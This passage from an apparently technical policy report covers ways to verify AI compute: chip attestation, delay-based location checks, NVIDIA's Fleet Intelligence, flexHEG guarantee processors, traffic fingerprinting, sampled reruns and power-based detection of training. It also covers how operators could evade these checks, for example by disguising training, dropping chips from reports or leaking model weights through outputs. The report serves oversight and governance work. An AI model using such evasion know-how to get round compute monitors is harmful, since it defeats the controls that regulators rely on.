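Attestation on an operator's own machines can still reveal that a hacker has replaced the monitor over the network, or that an administrator has disabled it without management's knowledge. A hospital that wants to demonstrate good faith could combine it with occasional inspections. But a determined owner might defeat the protection while the recipient still received valid reports, so an attestation from the owner's premises is weak evidence that the owner hasn't tampered with the monitor. A recipient that suspects the owner should insist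 on a machine hosted by a third party, or on hardware with its own physical protection, such as an enclosure that responds to tampering.

### Performance costs and hardware support in 2026

Running a model in a trusted execution environment slows it down, mainly because the hardware has to encrypt the data and commands that pass between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on the same server with the protection on and off. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with it on. Software that groups many commands together can avoid most of this delay, but the standard versions often don't.

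| Workload | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests on B200 GPUs, well configured | About 1–3% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same, with standard software settings | 30–40% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200 GPUs | 10–13% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests on B300 GPUs | 1–7.5% of throughput | NVIDIA |
| Agent with a proof for each response, on Amazon's cloud | 25–38% longer processing, plus 0.1 seconds per proof | Jin and colleagues |

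For an operator with 10,000 GPUs, a 2% performance loss is equivalent to losing 200 of them. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company and NVIDIA sells the chips, so they all have an interest in reporting small losses. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, although its own results go as low as 92.5%. Asad and Grunseid did not measure startup, attestation or traffic between servers, so their training figure may not hold for runs on thousands of chips. KNOX's attestations added less than 1% overhead, but that excludes the overhead of the protected environment itself.

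Operators can already buy or rent suitable hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested one H100 in a confidential virtual machine, a combination that Google Cloud offers. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs also support confidential computing, across up to eight GPUs in the B200 and B300 systems. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips.

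Support for confidential computing is uneven outside NVIDIA's range. Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not support it as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A rule requiring attestation everywhere would therefore have to exempt some hardware or force operators to replace it. Recipients would also need staff who can check the attestations. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents reported problems validating attestations and 75% reported a skills shortage.

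## Chips that report their identity and location

A genuine chip running approved software passes attestation wherever it is. Its location matters to the United States, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China but often can't tell where a chip goes after its first sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers took about 100,000 restricted GPUs into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million.

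Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals often don't penetrate data-centre walls, and a chip's owner can fake them cheaply. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, therefore favours estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies to servers elsewhere. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that this method is much less precise, but precise enough to help enforce export controls.

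### How a delay sets a maximum distance

The method relies on landmarks, which are servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends back the signature, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. If T is the total time, S is the shortest time in which the chip could produce the signature, and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no further away than

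d = v × (T − S) / 2

The travel time is divided by two because the signal travels out and back. Suppose the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds (ms) and signing takes at least 1 ms. The signal then spent at most 3 ms travelling, or 1.5 ms each way. Light travels about 200 km per ms in optical fibre, so the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per ms, so the limit is 450 km.

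The 450 km limit holds however the signal travelled. The 300 km limit holds only if the operator has no faster route than fibre, such as a radio link. Both limits also assume that signing takes at least S. If it takes less, the chip could be further away, by up to 100 km in fibre for each millisecond of difference. A recipient who isn't sure how long signing takes can subtract no signing time and accept wider limits of 600 km for any route and 400 km for fibre.

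An operator can always delay a chip's reply by holding it back or routing it through another country, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal's travel time allows. The operator therefore can't make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is, only farther away, so a chip in Shanghai can't pass as one within 300 km of Singapore.

This also means the check can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. It can show that a chip is outside China only if some landmark receives a reply so fast that the whole circle of possible locations around that landmark lies outside China. If every reply is slow, the possible area may cover much of the world. This doesn't establish where the chip is, but AI Frontiers notes that regulators could treat such a wide area as a sign of tampering.

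Replies from honest chips can also be slow. In an example from IAPS, data sent from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, travelled 11,050 km via Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. Even with no other delays, a recipient using the fibre limit would overestimate the distance by almost half. After applying the vacuum limit to real network delays, IAPS thought this method might fail to confirm an honest chip's location more than half the time.

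### Narrowing the area

Each reply places the chip within a circle around the landmark that received it, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. For example, if two landmarks are 500 km apart and each puts the chip within 300 km, the overlap is 100 km wide and about 330 km long. With only one landmark, the chip could be anywhere in a circle 600 km across. A third landmark, away from the line between the first two, could reduce the overlap further.

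An unsigned technical outline that builds on IAPS's work and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to get tighter limits from real networks. The landmarks first time their connections to one another. Because the distances between them are known, these timings can be used to estimate a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the observations fall within it. Each landmark then times the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and uses the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay.

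These limits are more useful than the physical ones but less certain, since about 5% of the observations used to set them fall outside them. They hold only if the operator's connection is no faster than those the landmarks measured. They also need regular updates as networks change.

The landmarks also have to be trustworthy, because one that falsely reported a very fast reply could make a distant chip seem close. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) to produce reliable locations even when a large fraction of the participants lie.

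The precision needed depends on the border. Seoul is about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, so a 300 km circle around Seoul excludes Qingdao but includes much of North Korea. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so telling them apart would take a much smaller circle. The unsigned outline recommends placing landmarks more densely near such borders.

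Even when a chip's location is known only imprecisely, a sudden change in its response time can suggest that someone has moved it. For example, a chip that has answered a landmark in 5 ms for months might start taking 40 ms. A change to the data centre's internet connection could also cause this, so IAPS treats such a change as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the chip has moved.

### Why the key must stay inside the chip

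Timing shows only that something near the landmark replied. The signature identifies the chip, provided that nothing else can produce that signature. If the owner could copy the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai. The nonce prevents the owner from having the chip sign replies in advance and storing them near the landmark.

GPUs generally can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor has to pass the messages on. This is safe if the processor can only relay them, because the nonce then has to travel to the GPU and the signature back, and any distance between the GPU and the processor adds to the delay. But if the processor could sign for the GPU, the landmark would locate the processor instead of the GPU.

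Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to NVIDIA's public documents, the key is on the chip, and is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. They suggest recognising each GPU by a hardware fingerprint, a measurable pattern particular to that GPU, so that there is no key to steal. In small-scale tests, they correctly re-identified up to 100% of GPUs. Doing this for 100,000 GPUs would be much harder, because the method would have to distinguish the GPUs in about five billion pairs.

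Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there. The recipient learns that the systems are together but not where they are. To move one system unnoticed, someone would have to move the whole group.

### Tests, accuracy and cost

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful test of delay-based location on NVIDIA's H100, using landmark servers rented from Google's cloud, but gives no accuracy figure. The test suggests that the method needs neither new chips nor specially built servers. It doesn't show how well the method would work if a chip's owner tried to fake its location.

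The best accuracy figures come from research on other networked computers. The unsigned outline cites a study that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. These figures are encouraging for ruling out a distant country, but a median is a poor guide near a border, because half of the errors are larger. Europe and the United States also have dense networks, and the outline says accuracy needs testing in each permitted country.

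IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years. The lower estimate is therefore more plausible for ruling out that chips are in a few particular countries than for locating them worldwide, unless the scheme can rent existing servers cheaply.

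Even the higher figure is small compared with the trade this spending would help to police. AI Frontiers reports that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. But neither estimate appears to include the cost of following up suspicious results, and the export-control agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is short of money and uses outdated technology.

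The main alternative is to send inspectors. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the two and found timed checks more cost-effective, according to CSET's *export controls* page. They concluded that the best system would probably combine timed checks with a few physical inspections. This makes sense because timed checks can cover a whole fleet every day but depend on the key, and inspectors can examine the actual chip, though only at a few sites.

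Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, similarly suggests using timed checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Avellar adds that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on and connected to reply. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage, so a recipient would also need a register of chips sold and a date by which each one should first report.

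### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to NVIDIA's own servers. The company planned to offer it as an optional software update, first on Blackwell chips.

The service NVIDIA announced that month, later named Fleet Intelligence, was also optional, so Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much to stop smuggling (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

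By the time the service became generally available in May 2026, it could monitor three generations of data-centre GPUs: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only the last two support attestation. According to NVIDIA, the program on each server collects:

- power use, temperature and how busy each GPU is
- memory errors and other hardware faults
- the state of the links between GPUs and of the wider network
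- the versions and settings of drivers and firmware
- an inventory of the operator's GPUs, grouped by site

NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it sends. The service is free. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous data on faults from all customers and plans to use it to predict failures.

NVIDIA made the service less optional in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the service. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about smuggling the next day.

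According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the aim is to verify which chips these companies have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery. NVIDIA said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes NVIDIA's claim that "tens of millions of GPUs" are in service in approved countries. The service covers a small share of that total, though the total may include GPUs outside data centres.

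The announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the requirement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no deadline and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

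The missing explanation of how the service determines location is particularly important. NVIDIA's technical description from May covers attestation in some detail but does not mention timing replies. According to that description, customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If an audit uses the location the operator entered at enrolment, that location is only the operator's unverified claim. Timed and signed replies would make the location much harder to fake, but this method might not work for Hopper chips because the service can't attest them.

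It is also unclear who receives the reports. NVIDIA says the program sends its data to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that Fleet Intelligence does not provide data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips on its own. Both statements could be true if NVIDIA hosts each customer's data without looking at it. In that case, months might pass before any outsider saw a suspicious gap in the reports, and the first to see it might be an auditor.

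### Can an operator switch Fleet Intelligence off?

Fleet Intelligence is not tamper-resistant as a whole, since the operator can remove the reporting program. An operator can hide a chip by leaving it out of the reports, without needing to forge its signature.

Fleet Intelligence could be tamper-evident if someone compared its records with sales records. Suppose a cloud company has bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 appear in the service. An auditor with both numbers could ask to see the other 1,000. Without the sales records, the auditor would see 9,000 healthy GPUs and no sign of a problem. But sales records can be hard to follow because chips often pass through server makers and distributors before reaching their final owner.

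NVIDIA can enforce the requirement by refusing to sell more chips to customers that don't comply, but it can't disable the chips they already have, because Fleet Intelligence has no way to do that. A growing cloud company that depends on the next generation of GPUs therefore has a strong reason to comply, while a shell company set up to buy one shipment does not. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves shell companies or distributors in third countries, and that the shell companies then disappear.

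The requirement may not even apply to such a buyer. On the day of NVIDIA's announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The requirement would have applied to that customer only if it was a specialist cloud company.

A stronger system would stop a chip from running unless it had recently proved its location, as with Petrie's expiring licences. IAPS suggests disabling chips that have not done so or limiting what they can do, for example by slowing their links to other chips. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory but would not require chips to be disabled or limited. NVIDIA opposes kill switches, partly because China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned whether NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors.

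### What location leaves out

A company can use a chip remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU's signed replies would be the same in both cases.

Renting chips has become an important way around export controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance for organisations that can't import the chips. The unsigned outline excludes remote use from what its system can detect, along with chips that a restricted country makes for itself. The Commerce Department has tried to close part of the gap with rules on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026,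 but enforcing them requires customer information that landmarks can't provide.

Location doesn't reveal much about the purpose of the computing either. IAPS suggests that a large cluster of chips in one place might mean someone is training a model, but notes that finding clusters this way would require locating chips to within a few kilometres. Fleet Intelligence provides better clues because it records how hard each GPU is working and which site it belongs to. These records might show that 5,000 GPUs had been busy for a month, but not whether a hospital or an army was renting them.

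Researchers have also tried to identify the chips used in training from the finished model. Training begins by filling a model with random numbers, and a GPU divides this work among its processing units. The number of units differs between chip types, with 132 in Hopper chips and 148 or 152 in Blackwell ones, and the division leaves a statistical trace in the finished weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...*, a group called UnemploymentLabs found traces matching Blackwell chips in several Chinese models with downloadable weights. But the traces did not show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them, so they could not prove that anyone had broken the export rules.

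Avellar therefore treats location, user and use as separate things to verify. To check the user, an exporter can search company records for hidden owners before a sale, though this doesn't show who gains access afterwards. To check the use, it can compare the customer's stated plans with its known line of business. Cloud companies could run similar checks on their customers. A front company with a convincing business might still pass, and accurate reports that its chips were in Singapore wouldn't expose it.

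## Dedicated monitoring hardware and outside instruments

A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, and the operator can remove software that would report the computation. The two main ways to measure without relying on the operator's software are to seal a separate processor in with the AI chip and to attach instruments to the power and network cables outside the machine.

### A second processor beside the chip

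The flexHEG (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is the most detailed plan of the sealed kind. Its second processor, which Petrie and colleagues call the guarantee processor, runs the monitoring code, holds the signing key and issues the reports. It would be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip's secrets.

Before trusting the hardware, rival states would want its design to be published. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Each enclosure could also hold three processors from different manufacturers, so that if one had a backdoor, the other two could outvote it.

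The guarantee processor's location determines what it can measure. It would have the best access inside the AI chip, but only the chip's manufacturer could put it there. A plug-in card would fit existing servers, but its readings would pass through parts that the operator might have altered. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. Companies other than the AI chip's manufacturer can make these controllers, and Amazon already installs its own. There, the guarantee processor would act as an interlock, meaning that all data going in or out would have to pass through it, so the operator couldn't give the chip one set of data and the monitor another.

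Only the traffic between chips shows that thousands of them are working together, for example to train one large model, because a single chip multiplies matrices in almost any AI job. The interlock has to keep up with each chip's data flows. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to roughly 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. A processor at the network controller has the least data to handle, but it misses the traffic between neighbouring chips unless it also reads their memory, which is harder to secure.

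### Counting computation and issuing receipts

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its capabilities. Adding up totals across a cluster can count some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

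In the flexHEG design, each device instead keeps a list of every device whose work contributed to its data:

1. When a device starts, its guarantee processor picks a new identifier and sets its own count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the device sends data to another, it attaches its whole list.
4. The receiving device adds any new entries to its own list. If both lists have the same entry, it keeps the higher count.

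After the exchange, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which adds up correctly. A list covering a million devices would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes AI chips pass to one another.

The total is correct only if the results of earlier work don't enter the cluster as ordinary data. The guarantee processor therefore hashes incoming data, which has to wait unless an auditor vouches for it. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and data had to wait three months, a developer who needed ten runs to reach 10²⁷ would take more than two years.

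Guarantee processors can also issue receipts, signed records of what data went in, how the chip processed it and what came out. During inference, when a finished model answers requests, a receipt could tie an answer to a particular model and show that the model had passed a required test, or that an oversight program was running at the time. The processors can combine many receipts into one general statement, so a regulator might learn only that a model's training stayed below a limit.

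A full set of receipts can also show what a data centre did not do. Petrie and colleagues call this method compute accounting. For example, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts account for 700,000 of them, the operator has to explain the other 20,000, and it can't have hidden a training run that used more than that.

A receipt describes a computation but not its purpose. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A claim such as "this model is safe" may also be too vague for a device to check. Someone would then have to examine the detailed records under supervision.

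### Leaving evidence or disabling the chip

An owner who could reach inside the enclosure might alter the measurements or take the key, so everything above depends on the enclosure keeping the owner out. The simplest enclosure would only reveal tampering, and could use seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and Aarne think someone might open a few enclosures without leaving a trace, but would struggle to do it across much of a data centre. Ansari argues that even states can't attack thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a backdoor inserted during manufacture the more serious threat.

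A more advanced enclosure responds to tampering automatically. A conductive mesh runs through the wall, and cutting it changes its electrical properties. Battery-powered sensors detect the change and trigger a response that can erase the keys or destroy the chip with a surge of stored charge. Petrie and Aarne think the surge could work on existing chips, whereas a version that triggers tiny built-in fuses would need new chips.

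Evidence of tampering is enough for reports about the past, because the recipient can disregard any device with a broken seal, but not for a promise about the future, such as never training a model above a certain size. An owner who no longer cared about being caught could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip, unless breaking in destroyed the chip. But automatic destruction makes false alarms expensive. An H100 costs about $30,000, so if one chip in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose $3 million worth of chips.

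Sealed enclosures already protect small processors that handle encryption keys. In April 2025, four products on sale had the highest rating under the US standard, and nobody had publicly broken them, although Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it needs so much cooling. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design than one around a single chip, but technicians would need to open it more often because chips fail.

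### How long a flexHEG would take to build

Petrie and Aarne divided the work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Verified records of a cluster's operations | About 24 person-years |
| Automated checks on those records | At least 14 person-years |

This adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a working system. The suggested budget is $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers had to build them into new chips, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development.

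The American think tank IFP has proposed a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, which would end with a mature prototype for industry to develop further. The proposal shares an author with the flexHEG reports, so it isn't an independent check on their figures.

Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, which is far simpler than checking a whole computation. Their list of future work still included an enclosure suited to AI data centres, an open processor design and the software to record and check a cluster's operations. A year later, Ansari still classed the design as needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but that now looks very unlikely based on their own estimates.

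### Instruments outside the machine

Outside instruments avoid some of these problems because they work with chips already in use, and their makers can put security ahead of speed. But the operator may suspect that the instruments are spying devices, so Baker and colleagues propose using simple, published designs and letting the operator scan the instruments and take apart a random sample. The recipient may suspect the operator of tampering, and can seal the instruments and inspect some of them.

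The main drawback of outside instruments is their imprecision. The recipient has to infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so small undeclared jobs may go unnoticed. Keeping the margin of error small might take one instrument per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

A network tap copies some or all of the data passing through a cable. Taps between AI chips could reveal the most about a computation, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. The taps would also be useless on encrypted data unless whoever received the copy had the key. The cables that connect a data centre to the outside world are much easier to tap.

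### Fingerprints of all traffic

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway for those outer cables. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through it in small packets, and the process works as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites any part of a packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Some of these parts have to be random, so the operator and the recipient each commit to a number before revealing it, and the gateway uses a combination that neither controls.
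2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the recipient, over a separate optical fibre.
4. A splitter, which divides the light in the fibre without any electronics, gives the operator a copy. The operator can then confirm that nothing except hashes went out.
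5. The operator stores the original data. The recipient can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less. When they published the design in April 2026, they had only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits a second. Speed shouldn't be the obstacle, because other researchers had already built hardware that rewrites packet headers at 100 gigabits a second.

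The design requires the gateway to be the only way out, so someone also has to check the building for hidden transmitters and extra cables. The gateway monitors what crosses the boundary but not what happens inside, so an operator could still run a secret job, though they would have trouble getting large results out.

### Rerunning a random sample

The hashes commit the operator to particular data, but they don't show that the declared model produced it. An operator could promise to use an approved model and then answer some requests with another. To check, the recipient picks some requests at random, obtains their full inputs and settings from the operator, reruns them on trusted machines, and compares the outputs.

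The operator and the recipient must both be able to trust the machines that do the checking. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the recipient supplies and runs, in a building where the operator controls what information leaves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which applies the method to detecting the theft of model weights, suggests using several checking servers run by independent teams.

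The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction f of jobs is misdeclared and the recipient checks n jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one misdeclared job is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of jobs are misdeclared, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are misdeclared, 300 checks succeed 26% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. These odds are nearly the same for a billion jobs as for a million. But the recipient has to choose the sample after receiving the hashes, or the operator could make sure to declare those jobs correctly.

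The formula also counts all jobs equally, whatever their size. A secret training run might be one job in a million, and 300 checks would almost certainly miss it. The recipient can avoid this by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. If the run used 1% of the data centre's chip-hours, 300 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including part of it.

Rounding differences complicate the comparison, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the rounded result. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the sum to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that such differences arise between types of GPU, and even on the same hardware when it schedules the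 work differently. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

*DiFR* (2025) therefore treats mismatches statistically. The recipient first runs the declared model on trusted hardware to learn how much honest results vary. It then recomputes the model's predictions, scores each word or part of a word in the operator's output against them, and sets a threshold for suspicion.

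A threshold also produces false alarms. If 0.1% of honest jobs fail the comparison, 3,000 checks will produce about three. If 0.1% of jobs are misdeclared, the recipient should expect to find about three real violations as well, so it would have to investigate every failed comparison. Tolerating small differences also leaves room to hide information in the outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model through its outputs in under three days.

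*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes removing this uncertainty by having operators also log their hardware, software versions and batch size (the number of requests the chip processed together). With this information, a program running on ordinary processors predicted the exact outputs of four types of NVIDIA GPU, so each check either passes or fails. The recipient doesn't need to own or trust NVIDIA's chips.

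An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that such emulation is around 10,000 times slower than using the chip itself. At that speed, emulating 300 samples of one GPU-second each would take about 35 days on one machine, or a day on 35 machines. This is practical for a random sample but not for checking everything.

### Telling training from inference

Rerunning jobs can check only those the operator has declared. To detect other jobs on the same chips, the recipient needs independent evidence of what the chips were doing, and power use can provide some. When chips train a large model, they draw a lot of power while computing and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that typically repeats about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that during the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the data centre's power use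 fluctuated by tens of megawatts. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests come and go independently.

Several studies have begun to report the error rates for power-based detection that Ansari found missing in April 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 models with downloadable weights and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. They then tried four ways of disguising training. One reduced detection to 48–88%, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

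GPUs also have built-in counters that measure power, among other things. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used these counters, read once a second, to detect disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp report an average accuracy of 98.2% across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest. The counters require no new equipment, but the operator controls the software that reads them.

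Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on an honest initial recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

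Both probes have to go on the cables of individual GPUs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre, taking at least two readings a second. With five minutes of data and a 1% false-alarm rate, their software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Checking every five minutes at that rate would produce about three false alarms a day, so they also analysed whole days at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. One of eight disguises evaded most of the five-minute checks, but the day-long analysis caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. These results look promising, but they come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

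Network traffic can also help distinguish training from answering requests, because chips that are training a model together have to share updates, while chips answering separate requests have much less to exchange. The classifier with 95% accuracy that Ansari cites combined network use with power and other measurements. Traffic will become less informative if developers adopt training methods that need less communication.

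### Maturity, cost and intrusiveness

Ansari's hardware paper classifies twenty mechanisms, of which seven monitor, six verify and seven enforce. It rates each as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative, and some receive more than one rating. Power monitoring is deployable now for detecting large computations, and near-term for recognising AI in particular. Workload classification is deployable now if the operator cooperates. On-chip operation counting, flexHEG receipts and proofs of training that are checked by rerunning it all require research and development. A fingerprinting gateway without a hardware prototype would also require research and development, though network taps are not among the twenty mechanisms.

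| Route | Maturity | Cost | What it exposes | New chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Needs research; main parts unbuilt | About $30 million for a prototype, on IFP's estimate | Little leaves the device, but it can read everything | Not if retrofitted; the most secure versions need them |
| Power probe on each GPU | Tested on single GPUs | Possibly one instrument per chip | Activity, and potentially details of the model | No |
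| Power meter for a data centre | Meters exist; detection tested in simulation | Low | Scale and timing of work | No |
| Taps between chips | Design stage | High: redesigned connections | Data from inside the computation | New connecting hardware |
| Fingerprints of outside traffic | Simulated in software | A few months' work for a demonstration, plus storage | Only hashes, until the recipient asks for data | No |
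| Rerunning a sample | Tested for inference; needs research for training | A small trusted cluster | Sampled inputs and outputs, and the model, inside that cluster | No |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. For domestic regulation, Ansari suggests starting with the counters that chips already have and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The autumn power studies add a middle option, an outside meter that needs no new chips and doesn't rely on the operator's readings.

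The outside instruments work best together. Suppose an operator declares only inference, but a power meter detects power fluctuations typical of training. The recipient can then ask for the data behind that day's traffic hashes and rerun a larger sample. If the declared jobs match the rerun results but account for only half of the power used, the operator still has to explain the rest. None of these instruments helps with undeclared compute, because the recipient has to know where to install them.

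Outside instruments also only observe. A flexHEG could refuse to continue a forbidden training run, but whoever receives a power meter's readings would need someone on site with the authority to disconnect the machines.

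## Legal duties to log, report and leave monitors in place

The law can give someone the authority to act on a monitor's readings. It can also oblige operators to keep records and send reports themselves, whatever hardware they own. A law can impose any of four duties without the others:

- to be able to log, so that whoever builds the system must equip it to record events
- to keep the logs for a set time
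- to report certain events to an authority
- not to disable the monitor

AI laws in Europe and the United States rarely ban disabling a monitor outright. More often they punish a consequence, such as missing logs. But a hospital that switches off the logging in a diagnostic system may not have broken the law if its only duty is to keep whatever logs exist, even though an inspector will find none. The system's manufacturer has also done its duty, because the system is still able to log.

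### Logging under the EU AI Act

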